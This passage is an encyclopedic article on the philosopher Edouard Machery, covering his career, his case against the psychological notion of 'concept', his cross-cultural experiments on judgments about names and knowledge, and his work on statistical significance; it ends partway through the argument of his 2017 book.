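# Edouard Machery: career, books and experimental philosophy

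## Education, posts and the Center for Philosophy of Science

Edouard Machery is a French philosopher of cognitive science, the study of how minds work through psychology, neuroscience, linguistics and related disciplines. He teaches at the University of Pittsburgh and directs its Center for Philosophy of Science. His book *Doing without Concepts* (2009) argues that psychologists should drop the notion of "concept", and *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) argues that philosophers should stop using their reactions to imagined cases to settle questions. He is a leading figure in experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to address philosophical questions. More recently, he has studied how readers judge machine-written poems.

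### From Paris to Pittsburgh

Machery grew up in France and at school wanted to become a mathematician. In his last year of high school he took philosophy, as French pupils do. He told Richard Marshall of the online magazine *3:AM* in about 2013 that he had found it harder than the mathematics he was learning, and rigorous in a different way. He specialized in philosophy at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where Sartre, Merleau-Ponty and Foucault had studied, and at the Sorbonne.

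Machery found the teaching disappointing and stale. It consisted mostly of phenomenology, the close description of first-person experience, and the history of philosophy. Analytic philosophy, the tradition dominant in English-speaking universities that emphasizes clarity and explicit argument, revived his interest. He says he discovered it by accident. A small group of analytic philosophers was already working in Paris, some of them at the Institut Jean Nicod, and he joined them. In The HPS Podcast's *Edouard Machery on 'Experimental Philosophy'*, he recalls that the philosophers of mind he met in those years worked closely with psychologists.

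The American philosopher Stephen Stich then invited him to visit Rutgers University in New Jersey. Machery credits Stich with an "extraordinary influence" on his thinking. When Marshall asked about his approach, he answered in Stich's words that no question worth answering belongs to philosophy alone, and that no productive philosophical method can ignore the sciences. Philosophers call this outlook naturalism. De Block (2022), in *Culture and Cognitive Science*, describes one form of it, in which philosophers use scientific results about culture and the mind to inform or transform old philosophical debates, including those about philosophy's own methods. Both of Machery's main books fit that description. Stich also became a regular co-author, beginning with a 2004 paper that compared American and Chinese judgments about what names refer to.

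The Sorbonne awarded Machery his doctorate in 2004 for a thesis on concepts. The topic was crowded around 2000, and most of those who wrote on it were philosophers of mind responding to Jerry Fodor or Christopher Peacocke. Machery did not want to refine Fodor's or Peacocke's theories further, and he believed that both men had misunderstood what psychologists were trying to learn when they studied concepts. So he turned to the psychologists' own experiments and theories, and wrote a thesis in the philosophy of science about how psychology uses one of its central notions.

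He also spent time in Berlin, at the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* records the post without dates. However, the Society lists his 2004 article on the evolution of animal minds, *Pour une approche évolutionniste de la cognition animale*, under that affiliation, which suggests he was there around the time he finished his doctorate.

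Pittsburgh's Department of History and Philosophy of Science hired Machery right after his PhD, he said on The HPS Podcast. Historians in such a department trace how theories, instruments and ideas came about, while philosophers ask what scientific theories mean, what counts as evidence for them and whether their key concepts hold up. The two kinds of work inform each other. For example, a claim about how science reaches its conclusions can be challenged with historical evidence of how scientists actually reached them. Machery says his colleagues there widened his interests from psychology to biology and then to general questions about science. As part of that expansion, he wrote a 2012 paper advising biologists to stop worrying about the definition of life.

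By early 2011 Machery was an associate professor. According to Leiter Reports' *Wash U/St. Louis Makes Bid for Pitt's Machery* (2011), Washington University in St. Louis offered him a senior position and the directorship of its program in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, and the University of California at San Diego then made him a senior offer as well. He declined both. The University of Pittsburgh's *Distinguished Faculty* list dates his appointment as Distinguished Professor to 2016, twelve years after his doctorate.

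### The Center and its director

Machery took over the Center for Philosophy of Science the same year, succeeding the Einstein scholar John Norton, who stepped down at the end of August 2016 after ten years. Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics and of psychoanalysis, had founded the Center in 1960. Carl Hempel, Ernest Nagel, Paul Feyerabend and Wilfrid Sellars, who were among the field's leaders at the time, spoke in its first annual lecture series.

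The Center mainly brings philosophers of science to Pittsburgh and gives them time to work. It offers visiting, postdoctoral and senior fellowships that last a term or an academic year. Fellows present their research at lunchtime talks, which the Center now streams on YouTube, and every four years past and present fellows gather for a conference. Since 2001 the Center and the university's library system have also run the PhilSci-Archive, a free online preprint server where philosophers of science share papers before journals publish them.

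Machery added a podcast, *Conversations at the Center*, in which he interviews fellows and guests. He told The HPS Podcast that philosophers of science have much to tell the public but too often reach only their colleagues. The series paused after 2024 and returned in February 2026 with the philosopher of physics David Wallace. In April, the Center for Philosophy of Science's *2 New Episodes of Conversations at the Center* (2026) announced interviews on the study of pain and on contraceptive research, and listed Machery as the Center's director.

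In 2011 Machery won the Chancellor's Distinguished Research Award for junior scholars. He had by then published more than 60 articles and chapters, and the selection committee noted that it had to look to considerably more experienced scholars for a fair comparison, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Chancellor's faculty awards announced* (2011). The Society for Philosophy and Psychology gave him its Stanton Prize in 2013, and its members later elected him president for 2023–24. Pittwire's *Pitt's Edouard Machery elected president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology* quotes the society's description of its members as "philosophically interested psychologists and psychologically interested philosophers". He also holds a Humboldt Research Award from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which took him to Bochum in December 2017. According to Ruhr University Bochum's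 *Edouard Machery*, he was to plan experiments there on concepts and animal cognition with the philosopher Albert Newen.

Machery's lesser posts include an adjunct research professorship at the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, a visiting professorship at Washington University in 2015 and a fellowship at Edinburgh in 2016, according to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *about the director*. An appointment in South Africa seems to have lapsed. The University of Johannesburg's *Research Associates & Visiting Profs* lists him as a Senior Research Associate from November 2022 to September 2025 and gives no later term. That appointment grew out of the Geography of Philosophy Project, an international study he helps lead of how people in different cultures think about knowledge and wisdom.

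### Judgments about cases and experimental philosophy

Much of Machery's work concerns a habit of argument illustrated by a story he told on The HPS Podcast. John arrives at a train station, sees that the clock reads three, and comes to believe, correctly, that it is three o'clock. But the clock has stopped and always reads three, so if he had looked five minutes earlier, he would have formed a false belief in the same way. Does John know that it is three o'clock?

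Most philosophers answer that John does not know the time. This answer is a judgment about a case, meaning a verdict on what is true in a described situation, real or imagined. Philosophers usually call it an "intuition", a word Machery finds misleading. They use the verdict to argue against a traditional account on which knowing something means believing it truly and with good reason. John's belief is true, and looking at a station clock is a good reason. If he still does not know the time, the account is wrong and knowledge must require something more. Stories of this kind are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used two of them against the traditional account in 1963.

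The argument depends on the verdict, and philosophers have generally tested such verdicts only on themselves or, at most, on close colleagues. Machery came to experimental philosophy because he worried that these people share an education, a set of theories and, for the most part, a Western upbringing. If people elsewhere said that John does know the time, it would be unclear whose answer a theory of knowledge should fit.

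In a narrow sense, experimental philosophy uses experiments, mostly of the kind social psychologists run, to study these judgments. Machery grants that the narrow sense has dominated the controversies, but he prefers a broader one that covers any empirical method relevant to a philosophical question, including statistical analysis of texts and historical research.

One of Machery's own projects shows what the broader sense adds. Neuroscientists often write that brain activity "represents" things in the world, and philosophers have responded with theories of what representation is. Machery and a philosopher at Indiana University studied how scientists use the word. They wrote four surveys describing realistic neuroscience experiments and asked participants which descriptions of the results they would accept. Participants readily agreed that the brain was "processing" a stimulus but were much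 less sure whether it was "representing" one, and it made little difference whether the brain state had a function.

Machery concludes that the scientific notion of representation is unclear. Hesitation on a questionnaire is only indirect evidence for this, since a careful scientist might hesitate simply because a short description leaves out too much. But the same scientists did not hesitate in this way about "processing", which counts against that explanation. Machery does not infer that neuroscience should drop the word "representation". He says an unclear notion may be useful, and he plans a book on what this one has done for the science. He also worries that, as members of the movement increasingly publish in scientific journals, some may forget that their results are supposed to bear on philosophy.

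### Race, human nature and the statistics of discovery

Machery has also written on race, human nature and morality, among other subjects. He argues that humans evolved to notice ethnic markers, such as dress and accent, and to prefer dealing with members of their own group. On this view, racism is a by-product that appears when skin color triggers the same response, and historians and anthropologists are needed to explain the forms it has taken in different places. He told Marshall that biologists and students of culture had each explained half of such phenomena while ignoring the other half. He thinks it legitimate to study human nature as one would study any other species, by looking for typical and stable patterns of behavior and thought, and he and Stephen Downes edited a 2013 reader on the dispute over human nature. He suspects that a sense of norms is an evolved trait but that morality,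 as a special kind of norm, is a cultural invention. His list of *Publications* also includes a 2016 chapter on implicit attitudes, the evaluations of social groups that psychologists try to measure without asking people directly, and papers on brain imaging, psychiatry and the interpretation of negative results.

The last of these reflects Machery's long-standing interest in statistics. In 2018 he and 71 co-authors, with the economist Daniel Benjamin listed first, published "Redefine Statistical Significance" in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The paper proposed lowering the customary threshold for claiming a new discovery from p < 0.05 to p < 0.005.

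The p-value is the probability of obtaining data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. A trial of a drug that does nothing will still produce p < 0.05 about one time in twenty, by chance. A "significant" finding may have more than a 5% chance of being false, because the share of false findings also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with.

A made-up example shows how large the gap can be. Scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with studies that detect a real effect 80% of the time. They find 80 of the real effects, but 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45, also pass. So 45 of the 125 "discoveries", or 36%, are wrong. If the threshold were 0.005 and the detection rate stayed at 80%, only four or five false hypotheses would pass, and about 5% of the discoveries would be wrong.

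A Bayesian calculation of how far the data should shift one's belief supports the same conclusion. Under a commonly used bound, the data multiply the odds in favor of an effect by at most 1/(−e · p · ln p). That is about 2.5 for p = 0.05, which is weak support for a surprising claim, and about 14 for p = 0.005.

The background to this was the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated published experiments, especially in psychology, and often failed to get the original result. Machery discussed the paper in 2020 on the podcast Journal Entries, whose guest page, *Edouard Machery*, lists the crisis and false positives among the episode's topics.

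The main objection to a stricter threshold is that it reduces false alarms but misses more real effects unless samples grow. The 5% figure above depends on studies still detecting 80% of real effects, which requires samples about 70% larger at the new threshold. If samples stay the same size, the detection rate drops to roughly 50%, and scientists miss 50 of the 100 real effects instead of 20. Larger samples cost money, and for a rare disease or a remote population they may not exist. A single default may also not suit every study, because a false alarm about a cheap and harmless treatment does less damage than a missed cure. And a lower threshold makes it harder, but not impossible, for researchers to run many analyses and report only the one that worked.

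Around 2013 Machery told Marshall that he was "skeptical of the call for statistical reform in psychology", and he was writing a defense of classical statistics, the tradition of significance testing that Bayesians criticize. The proposal he later signed is partly consistent with that position, since it keeps the classical test and changes only the threshold a result has to cross. The argument for changing the threshold fits less well, because it relies on the share of true hypotheses among those tested, which is the sort of prior probability that classical statisticians have tried to do without.

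## Why Machery thinks psychology should drop the notion of "concept"

Machery's doctorate on concepts led to a paper, "Concepts Are Not a Natural Kind" (2005), and then to *Doing without Concepts* (2009). The book's title is a little misleading, because he thinks people have more concepts than psychologists suppose, usually several for a single category such as dogs. A review in the journal *Analysis*, *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010), also argues that he in fact multiplies concepts. He wants to remove only the word "concept", and only from the technical vocabulary of psychology.

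His argument has four steps:

1. Psychologists use "concept" for the information about a category that the mind retrieves by default when it sorts, infers or reasons.
2. At least three kinds of stored information fit that description: prototypes, exemplars and theories.
3. These have so little in common that concepts do not form a natural kind, the sort of class about which scientists can make many discoveries at once.
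4. Scientists should drop a term that fails to pick out a natural kind, unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the costs. For "concept" they do not.

In 2010 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Machery's *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, a summary of the book, with 26 commentaries and his reply. Most commentators accepted much of the evidence but rejected the conclusion.

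### What psychologists mean by a concept

Machery defines a concept of dogs as a body of information about dogs that the mind stores in long-term memory and uses by default in most of the processes that lead to judgments about dogs. This default information is only part of what people know about a thing. For example, most people would immediately agree that a cheetah can outrun a man. They know that a newborn or arthritic cheetah could not, but they don't think of such animals when they read the sentence. Machery calls this further information background knowledge, which the mind can retrieve when the default information is not enough.

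Machery draws support from a 1982 experiment in which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou measured how quickly people confirmed that a thing has a certain property. They confirmed that skunks stink about as quickly after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that had stunk up the neighborhood. But they took longer to confirm that one can walk on a roof after a sentence about renovation than after one about a roof creaking under a repairman. Some information seems to come to mind whatever the context, and Machery reserves the word "concept" for that information.

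Philosophers of mind usually ask a different question from psychologists. Jerry Fodor, for example, wanted to know what makes a person able to think about dogs as dogs, and so to have beliefs and desires about them. An answer need not explain why people recognize a typical dog faster than an odd-looking one, and psychologists can explain that difference without saying what makes a thought be about dogs. Fodor ended a 2003 review of a survey of the psychology of concepts by advising people to read the book but not to believe it. Machery thinks Fodor was faulting psychologists for not answering a question they had not asked.

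The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence reply that two disciplines can study different aspects of the same thing. They take a concept to be a mental symbol, rather like a word, with a prototype, exemplars and a theory attached to it. Machery objects that psychologists would then be wrong whenever they say that concepts are prototypes, and that a good account of a scientific term should not make most of what scientists say with it false. This is also a problem for Machery, because on his own view a psychologist who says that all concepts are prototypes is mistaken, although she is at least talking about the right subject.

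### The evidence for prototypes, exemplars and theories

A prototype of dogs is a stored summary of their typical properties. An exemplar is a stored memory of one particular dog. A theory, in this sense, is causal or explanatory knowledge about dogs. Since the 1970s, psychologists had mostly treated these as rival accounts of what every concept is, and each camp looked for results that the others could not explain.

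A made-up example shows how prototypes and exemplars can lead to different judgments. Suppose a person has met three members of a category, each with two of three features. If 1 marks a feature that is present and 0 one that is absent, the stored items are 110, 101 and 011. Each feature occurs in two of the three, so the prototype is 111. The person now meets two more items, 111 and 110. A prototype model counts each item's matches with the prototype. For each stored item, the exemplar model used here starts at 1 and multiplies by 0.2 for every mismatch with the item being judged. It then adds up the three results.

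| Item met | Matches with prototype 111 | Similarity to 110 | Similarity to 101 | Similarity to 011 | Exemplar total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 of 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 110 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 |

The prototype model ranks 111 as the better member, while the exemplar model ranks 110 higher because one perfect match outweighs three near misses. If the exemplar model counted matches with all the stored items instead of multiplying, 111 would score 6 and 110 would score 5, and the two models would agree.

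Barbara Malt tested for the two strategies in 1989. She taught people new categories and then had them sort new items. In some conditions people seemed to compare each new item with the old one it most resembled, and in others they seemed to check for features typical of the category. Their response times showed a priming effect only when they seemed to be using remembered items. Machery concludes that people can sort with either prototypes or exemplars, depending on the conditions.

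Evidence for theories comes from cases in which similarity gives the wrong prediction. In a 1989 experiment, Lance Rips asked people about a round object about three inches across. They found it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza but thought it more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that quarters have a fixed size and pizzas do not. In a 2000 study, Proffitt and colleagues asked tree experts (landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers) to judge how strongly facts about some trees supported conclusions about others. A leading similarity-based model predicted that typical trees would support stronger conclusions, but the experts often reasoned about possible causal mechanisms instead.

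There is better evidence that theories work differently from prototypes and exemplars than that prototypes and exemplars work separately from each other. James Virtel and Gualtiero Piccinini point out that most of Malt's drawings of animals showed no marks of an individual, so it is doubtful that people were storing memories of particular animals. Safa Zaki and Joe Cruz add that some results Machery cites for prototypes came from comparisons with an unnecessarily restricted exemplar model. When researchers allowed that model to account for differences in how consistently people respond, it fitted the data better than the prototype model. Machery answers that exemplar models do best with artificial items such as dot patterns, and that physicians in training acquire several largely independent kinds of knowledge about diseases. His view also predicts that people will hesitate when two processes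 give conflicting answers. A 1991 study by Allen and Brooks found such conflicts, although between exemplars and an explicit rule.

### From three kinds to dropping the word

Machery's heterogeneity hypothesis is that a person typically has three concepts of the same category, and that these have little in common. A prototype contains typical facts about the category, a set of exemplars contains particular cases, and a theory contains knowledge of causes. The three often serve different processes and are probably learned in different ways.

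Machery uses "natural kind" to mean a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common causal mechanism. Water is a natural kind. Chemists can extend what they learn about one sample to others because all samples consist of the same molecules. Machery told Marshall that a science of concepts would be like a science of Tuesdays. If the heterogeneity hypothesis is true, psychologists cannot extend what they learn about one concept to others as chemists can with samples of water.

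All concepts are stored in long-term memory and used in higher cognition. Machery says psychologists did not discover these shared properties, since they use them to decide what counts as a concept. Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira reply that a broad kind can contain narrower ones, as metal contains gold and lead, and that a broad kind will naturally support fewer generalizations. Machery grants that no sharp line separates few generalizations from many, but says that concepts clearly support only a few. The comparison with metal still seems to weaken his case, because chemists have learned much about metals as such even though metals differ a good deal. Variety alone therefore cannot settle the dispute. It depends on how many findings hold for all concepts, and nobody in the exchange offers an agreed way of counting them.

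The last step of Machery's argument is practical, because the word "concept" might be useful even if concepts are not a natural kind. He thinks the word encourages psychologists to look for a single theory of everything it covers, and distracts them from asking how the three kinds work together, including when each comes into play and what happens when they conflict. Scientists who need a general expression can say "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition".

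The claim that the notion of "concept" harms psychology is the weakest step in Machery's argument, and he concedes that it is "partly speculative". Nina Strohminger and Bradley Moore observe that his book describes decades of productive research by people who used the word freely, and that rivalry between the camps may even have helped. Other critics say that his reasoning would also be grounds for dropping "algorithm", "nutrient" and "representation". He replies that only "concept" encourages a bad habit, because psychologists try to build one theory of all concepts but not one of all representations.

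### Three parts of one concept?

Hybrid theorists accept all three kinds of information but regard them as parts of a single concept of dogs. Whether they disagree with Machery about more than wording depends on what makes two pieces of information parts of one concept. Machery requires that using one piece make the other easier to retrieve, and that the two not produce conflicting verdicts that the person regards as equally authoritative. For example, someone may think of grandmothers both as gray-haired and as mothers of parents. If she meets a young-looking grandmother, the definition overrides the stereotype, so both can belong to one concept.

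Machery and Selja Seppälä tested the second condition with pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the pair, accepted both sentences. Machery and Seppälä suggest that people consult a theory for one sentence and a prototype for the other, and treat neither as decisive.

The psychologist Frank Keil objects that a man two meters tall is tall among gymnasts and short among basketball players, yet nobody infers that there are two concepts of tallness. Context may likewise change the weight of different parts of a single concept. Machery answers that "tall" keeps its meaning while the standard of comparison changes, whereas "vegetable" itself has more than one meaning. But he admits he has no clear evidence that people would accept the contradictory sentences without the words "in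 a sense", which encourage people to look for a second meaning.

Andrea Scarantino raises a further difficulty, based on Keil's earlier work. When Keil described a raccoon that someone had altered to look exactly like a skunk, people judged that it was still a raccoon. Their theory of animals overrode the prototype, just as the definition of a grandmother overrides gray hair. By Machery's second condition, the theory and the prototype could therefore be parts of one concept of raccoons. This pattern did not hold for artifacts, so people may have one concept of some things and several of others.

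### Other ways to divide concepts

Piccinini and Sam Scott agree that concepts come in different kinds but would divide them differently. In the version Piccinini defends with Virtel, the main division is between implicit concepts, whose information the language faculty cannot access directly, and explicit concepts, whose information it can use. Machery had answered Piccinini and Scott in "How to Split Concepts" (2006). In 2010 he replied that even if prototypes and exemplars served the same kind of process, theories would still serve a different one. This reply supports at least two kinds of concept, not necessarily three, and gives no reason to prefer his division to Piccinini's.

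Daniel Weiskopf thinks concepts are even more varied than Machery does, but he keeps the general term. For him "concept" names a functional kind, a class whose members belong together because of the job they do. He thinks psychologists need the word to explain how creatures with concepts can think about what is not in front of them and combine ideas freely, and to distinguish the prototypes used in thought from those used in vision.

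Machery agrees that concepts have a common function but denies that this is enough to justify keeping the term. He says someone comparing species would learn more by asking which animals have prototypes and which have causal theories. He also considers free combination an arbitrary test of whether something is a concept. A prototype that combined with only some other ideas would fail it, even if the person used it to sort things just like any other prototype. His replacement phrase can still separate thought from vision, but using it that way keeps the category under a longer name. His dispute with Weiskopf then comes down to whether using the shorter name does harm.

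### The dispute with neo-empiricists

Machery also disagrees with Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz about what concepts are made of. According to these neo-empiricists, someone who recognizes a dog retrieves stored perceptual representations of dogs and matches them to what she sees, so using a concept is a form of imagining. Their opponents hold that concepts are amodal, meaning that they do not belong to any of the senses and may be more like words. If neo-empiricists are right about all concepts, then prototypes, exemplars and theories share a format after all. Prinz accepts that the three are distinct but still regards concepts as unified.

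Machery has three complaints about the evidence neo-empiricists offer. They test their predictions against a single "amodal prediction", although amodal theories differ in what they predict and some predict the same results as neo-empiricism. They also cite tasks in which everyone expects people to use imagery, such as counting the windows of one's home from memory. And they mostly study concrete things that are easy to picture, whereas people seem to represent numerical magnitudes without using any sensory format. Brain scans have not settled the question, because thinking about a word often activates areas near those used in perception, but not the same ones.

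Guy Dove objects that poor evidence for perceptual concepts is not evidence for amodal ones, and he favors a mixture of the two. Some patients with brain damage lose mainly words that are easy to picture, while others lose mainly words that are hard to picture, which suggests two formats. If so, prototypes may also come in two formats, and Machery's reasoning might require psychologists to give up "prototype" as well. Machery replies that people may use the perceptual representations only in certain contexts, in which case those representations are not concepts by his definition. He has since moved further toward the amodal side, notably in a 2016 paper. On that view, all concepts share one important property, but a natural kind needs many more.

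### Doubts about "by default"

Several of Machery's replies rely on the idea that some information comes to mind in every context. Barsalou came to doubt this because people's judgments of what is typical vary. When different people rate how typical various birds are, their ratings correlate at only about 0.5, and one person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.8. He concluded that people assemble concepts afresh for each task. Machery answers that disagreement between people doesn't show whether each person retrieves the same information every time, and that a correlation of 0.8 means one person's ratings are quite stable. The mind may retrieve a default and then adjust it to the situation.

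Thomas Blanchard presses the point about theories in particular. Rips did not hurry his participants, and Smith and Sloman failed to reproduce his result when they told people to answer quickly. Rips's participants may have been drawing on background knowledge. Machery says that information is a default if it comes to mind in every context, and that speed is only a sign of this. This clarifies the definition, but the problem remains because answering in a hurry is also a context. A 2006 study by Luhmann and colleagues helps him more, because people who had just learned how the features of imaginary animals caused one another used that knowledge even when they had to respond as fast as possible.

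Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, mainly objects to the phrase "by default" in Machery's definition. He argues that Machery should not build stability into the definition, since whether people rely on stable information should be settled by experiment. The definition also doesn't clearly match current usage. Eleanor Rosch, a pioneer of prototype research, wrote in 1999 that people create prototypes anew "on the fly". Löhr thinks psychologists should ask how memory makes the right information available at the right moment, whatever its type. People who reflect on tomatoes usually conclude that they are fruit that shops keep with the vegetables. To him, this suggests that people have a single concept of tomatoes, containing an inconsistency they can resolve by thinking about it.

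Machery had rejected a similar appeal to reflection in 2010 because what people would say after reflecting cannot explain how they sort things in most ordinary circumstances. Giving up the idea that people retrieve certain information by default would not necessarily save the word "concept" either. The psychologist Linda Smith also denies that people retrieve stable bodies of information, and she concluded that there are no concepts.

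Philosophers were still citing the 2010 exchange in 2024 and 2025, but psychologists have not stopped using the word "concept". Machery has had more success with his narrower claim that it is pointless to ask whether concepts are really prototypes, exemplars or theories. Löhr agrees with that claim but rejects the proposal to drop the word.

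## Experiments on philosophical judgments and the case against relying on them

Machery's best-known experiment concerns proper names. Philosophers of language have two main theories of how a name refers to a person. According to descriptivism, speakers associate a description with the name, and the name refers to whoever fits it best. According to the causal-historical theory, a name is first given to a person and then passed from speaker to speaker, and it refers to that person even if everything speakers believe about him is false.

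Saul Kripke, who proposed the causal-historical theory, argued for it with a story about the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. If descriptivism is right, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel", because he fits their description. Kripke thought they plainly are not, and almost all philosophers agreed, including most of his opponents.

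### The Gödel case in New Jersey and Hong Kong

In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues suspected that this agreement did not hold across cultures. Psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Since Kripke's theory relies on the causal history of a name, the team predicted that Westerners would favor it more often.

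They tested 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all in English. Each student read two stories like Kripke's, one about Gödel and one about the Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih, and said whether the speaker was talking about the real discoverer or the thief. Each answer that fitted Kripke's theory scored 1, so totals ran from 0 to 2. The Rutgers students averaged 1.13 and the Hong Kong students 0.63, which means they gave Kripke's answer about 57% and 32% of the time. The difference was statistically significant. Even the Rutgers students were not far from a 50-50 split on a case that philosophers thought obvious.

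The prediction failed for two other stories, in which nobody fits the description that speakers associate with a name. The averages for these stories were 1.23 and 1.32, which did not differ significantly. The team suggested that the stories may have been too long, or that students everywhere may have been reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about no one. They admitted they had not shown that attention to causes explained the Gödel result.

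They concluded that philosophers cannot assume that everyone shares their judgments about names. They wrote that a project resting on the judgments of Western philosophers alone "smacks of narcissism in the extreme" unless someone can explain why those judgments are better. *Against Arguments from Reference*, by Mallon, Machery and colleagues, extended the point to other debates. For example, if nothing fits what people once believed about races, a descriptivist may conclude that "race" refers to nothing, while a follower of Kripke can say that it refers to real populations that people were wrong about. If judgments about reference vary, philosophers should not use a theory of reference to settle whether races exist.

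### Objections to the Gödel study

Several critics thought the question was ambiguous. Kripke himself had distinguished what a name refers to from what a speaker has in mind. If two people see Smith raking leaves and mistake him for Jones, the name "Jones" still refers to Jones, but in a sense they are talking about Smith. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood raised a different ambiguity. A student might answer from the point of view of the speaker, who doesn't know about the theft, or the narrator, who does. Their experiments showed that this ambiguity affected Western participants' answers.

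Machery addressed the distinction between what a speaker refers to and what a name refers to in a 2015 paper with Sytsma and Max Deutsch, a prominent critic of experimental philosophy. Sytsma and Livengood ran a new cross-cultural study with two colleagues. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) cites both among the evidence that the cross-cultural difference is real, along with experiments by James Beebe and Ryan Undercoffer. Beebe and Undercoffer's *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions* reviews the objections and notes that many critics remained unconvinced. The ambiguity probably affected the size of the original difference but does not seem to have created it.

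Genoveva Martí objected that the students had given opinions about reference. Such opinions, she argued, are no better evidence about names than a layperson's opinions about grammar are about sentences. She held that the relevant evidence is how people use names. In 2009 Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly De Blanc therefore compared answers to the original kind of question with judgments about whether a sentence containing the name was true. The two largely agreed. This weakens Martí's objection but doesn't remove it, because someone who judges another person's sentence is still not using the name to talk about anyone.

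Others, including Michael Devitt, replied that experts judge such cases better than students do. Machery tested this "expertise defense" in a 2012 paper by surveying people who study language professionally. Philosophers of language and semanticists gave Kripke's answer more often than specialists in fields such as sociolinguistics and historical linguistics did. All of them know a good deal about language, so expertise in general does not lead to one answer. The result also fits Machery's suspicion that philosophers learn the accepted verdict in their training. However, it does not show which group of experts is right, and a defender of Kripke could say that semanticists are the ones who study the relevant question.

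### Wide agreement about knowledge

Early work on Gettier cases, such as the story of the stopped clock, also suggested a cultural divide. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported that most of their East Asian and South Asian participants, unlike the Western ones, said that the person in such a case does know. But each Asian group had only 23 people. Machery and Stich later returned to the question with larger teams and got quite different results.

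In their main story, Paul's wife Mary has not come home. He calls a hospital, which confirms that it admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and he rushes there. The patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul is right that his wife is in a hospital, but only by luck, like John with the stopped clock.

The researchers asked about Paul's knowledge in two ways. The plain question was whether he knew or did not know that his wife was in a hospital. In the contrast question, people chose between two answers, that he knew or that he thought he knew but did not actually know. The researchers added the contrast question because people sometimes say that someone "knows" something when they mean only that he feels sure.

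*Gettier Across Cultures* covers 64 people in the United States, 37 in Brazil, 40 in India and 104 in Japan, who answered in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. On the contrast question, between 65% and 95% denied knowledge, depending on the country and which of two Gettier stories they read, and the countries did not differ significantly. On the plain question, only about a third of the Bengali speakers denied knowledge. Machery and colleagues suspect this is because the Bengali verb *jáná* does not always separate knowing from believing.

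The 2015 study has a check on whether the contrast question pushes people toward the more sophisticated-sounding answer. Participants also read about a man looking at a red table in good light, and far fewer of them denied that he knew its color. The researchers left out many people who thought that a character's belief was unjustified, but including them produced much the same pattern.

In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), Machery, Stich and colleagues analyzed answers from 2,230 people at 24 sites in 23 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, and in 17 languages. On the contrast question, a clear majority denied knowledge at 23 of the sites, usually between 70% and 90%. Three-quarters of the participants from the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, did so. The exception was a sample of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which was too small to support a firm conclusion.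 People across very different cultures thus agree that a lucky true belief can fall short of knowledge. Answers to the plain question were more mixed, with significant majorities denying knowledge at eight sites and granting it at five. People therefore also use "know" and its translations more loosely than philosophers do.

Machery and colleagues found no difference between men and women either, contrary to some earlier reports. More conscientious people were less likely to deny knowledge, and nobody has a good explanation of why. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied knowledge, the model would predict that about 60% of the most conscientious would. People who did well on a short test of careful thinking were more likely to give the philosophers' answer. The odds were two to three times as high for those with the top score as for those who got everything wrong. This result gives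 some support to philosophers who say that only reflective judgments should count.

Machery and Stich later led the Geography of Philosophy Project with the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*. The project, funded by the John Templeton Foundation, has a broader task than collecting verdicts on Gettier cases, since people can agree that Paul does not know and still have different ideas of what knowing requires.

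Machery also co-authored a large replication project, led by Florian Cova, in which 20 teams repeated 40 experimental philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% replicated, compared with less than 40% in a similar project in psychology. However, the 70% figure is an average over many kinds of study, and the reversal on Gettier cases suggests that early reports of cultural differences could be among the failures.

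### The argument of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*

In his 2017 book, Machery uses these experiments to make a general argument against the method of cases, which is the use of such verdicts to test claims about what must or could be so. These claims concern metaphysical necessity, meaning what could not have been otherwise even under different laws of nature. Examples include whether someone could be responsible for an action she could not have avoided, and whether a physical copy of a person could have a different mind.

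In the book, Machery distinguishes two influences on such verdicts. Demographic effects are differences between groups of people, as in the Gödel study. Presentation effects are differences caused by how the story is told. For example, whether people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley toward one person to save five depends partly on which other trolley cases they have just read. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* on The Brains Blog, Machery concedes that these effects are rarely very large but thinks they can add up.

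He calls his first argument Unreliability:

1. Unreliable judgments are seriously defective as sources of knowledge.
2. Most of the philosophical cases that researchers have tested elicit unreliable judgments.
3. If so, most philosophical cases probably do.
4. When most judgments of some kind are probably this defective, people should suspend judgment, except where they know that a particular one is an exception.
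5. So philosophers should suspend judgment about cases, except those that they know to elicit reliable judgments.

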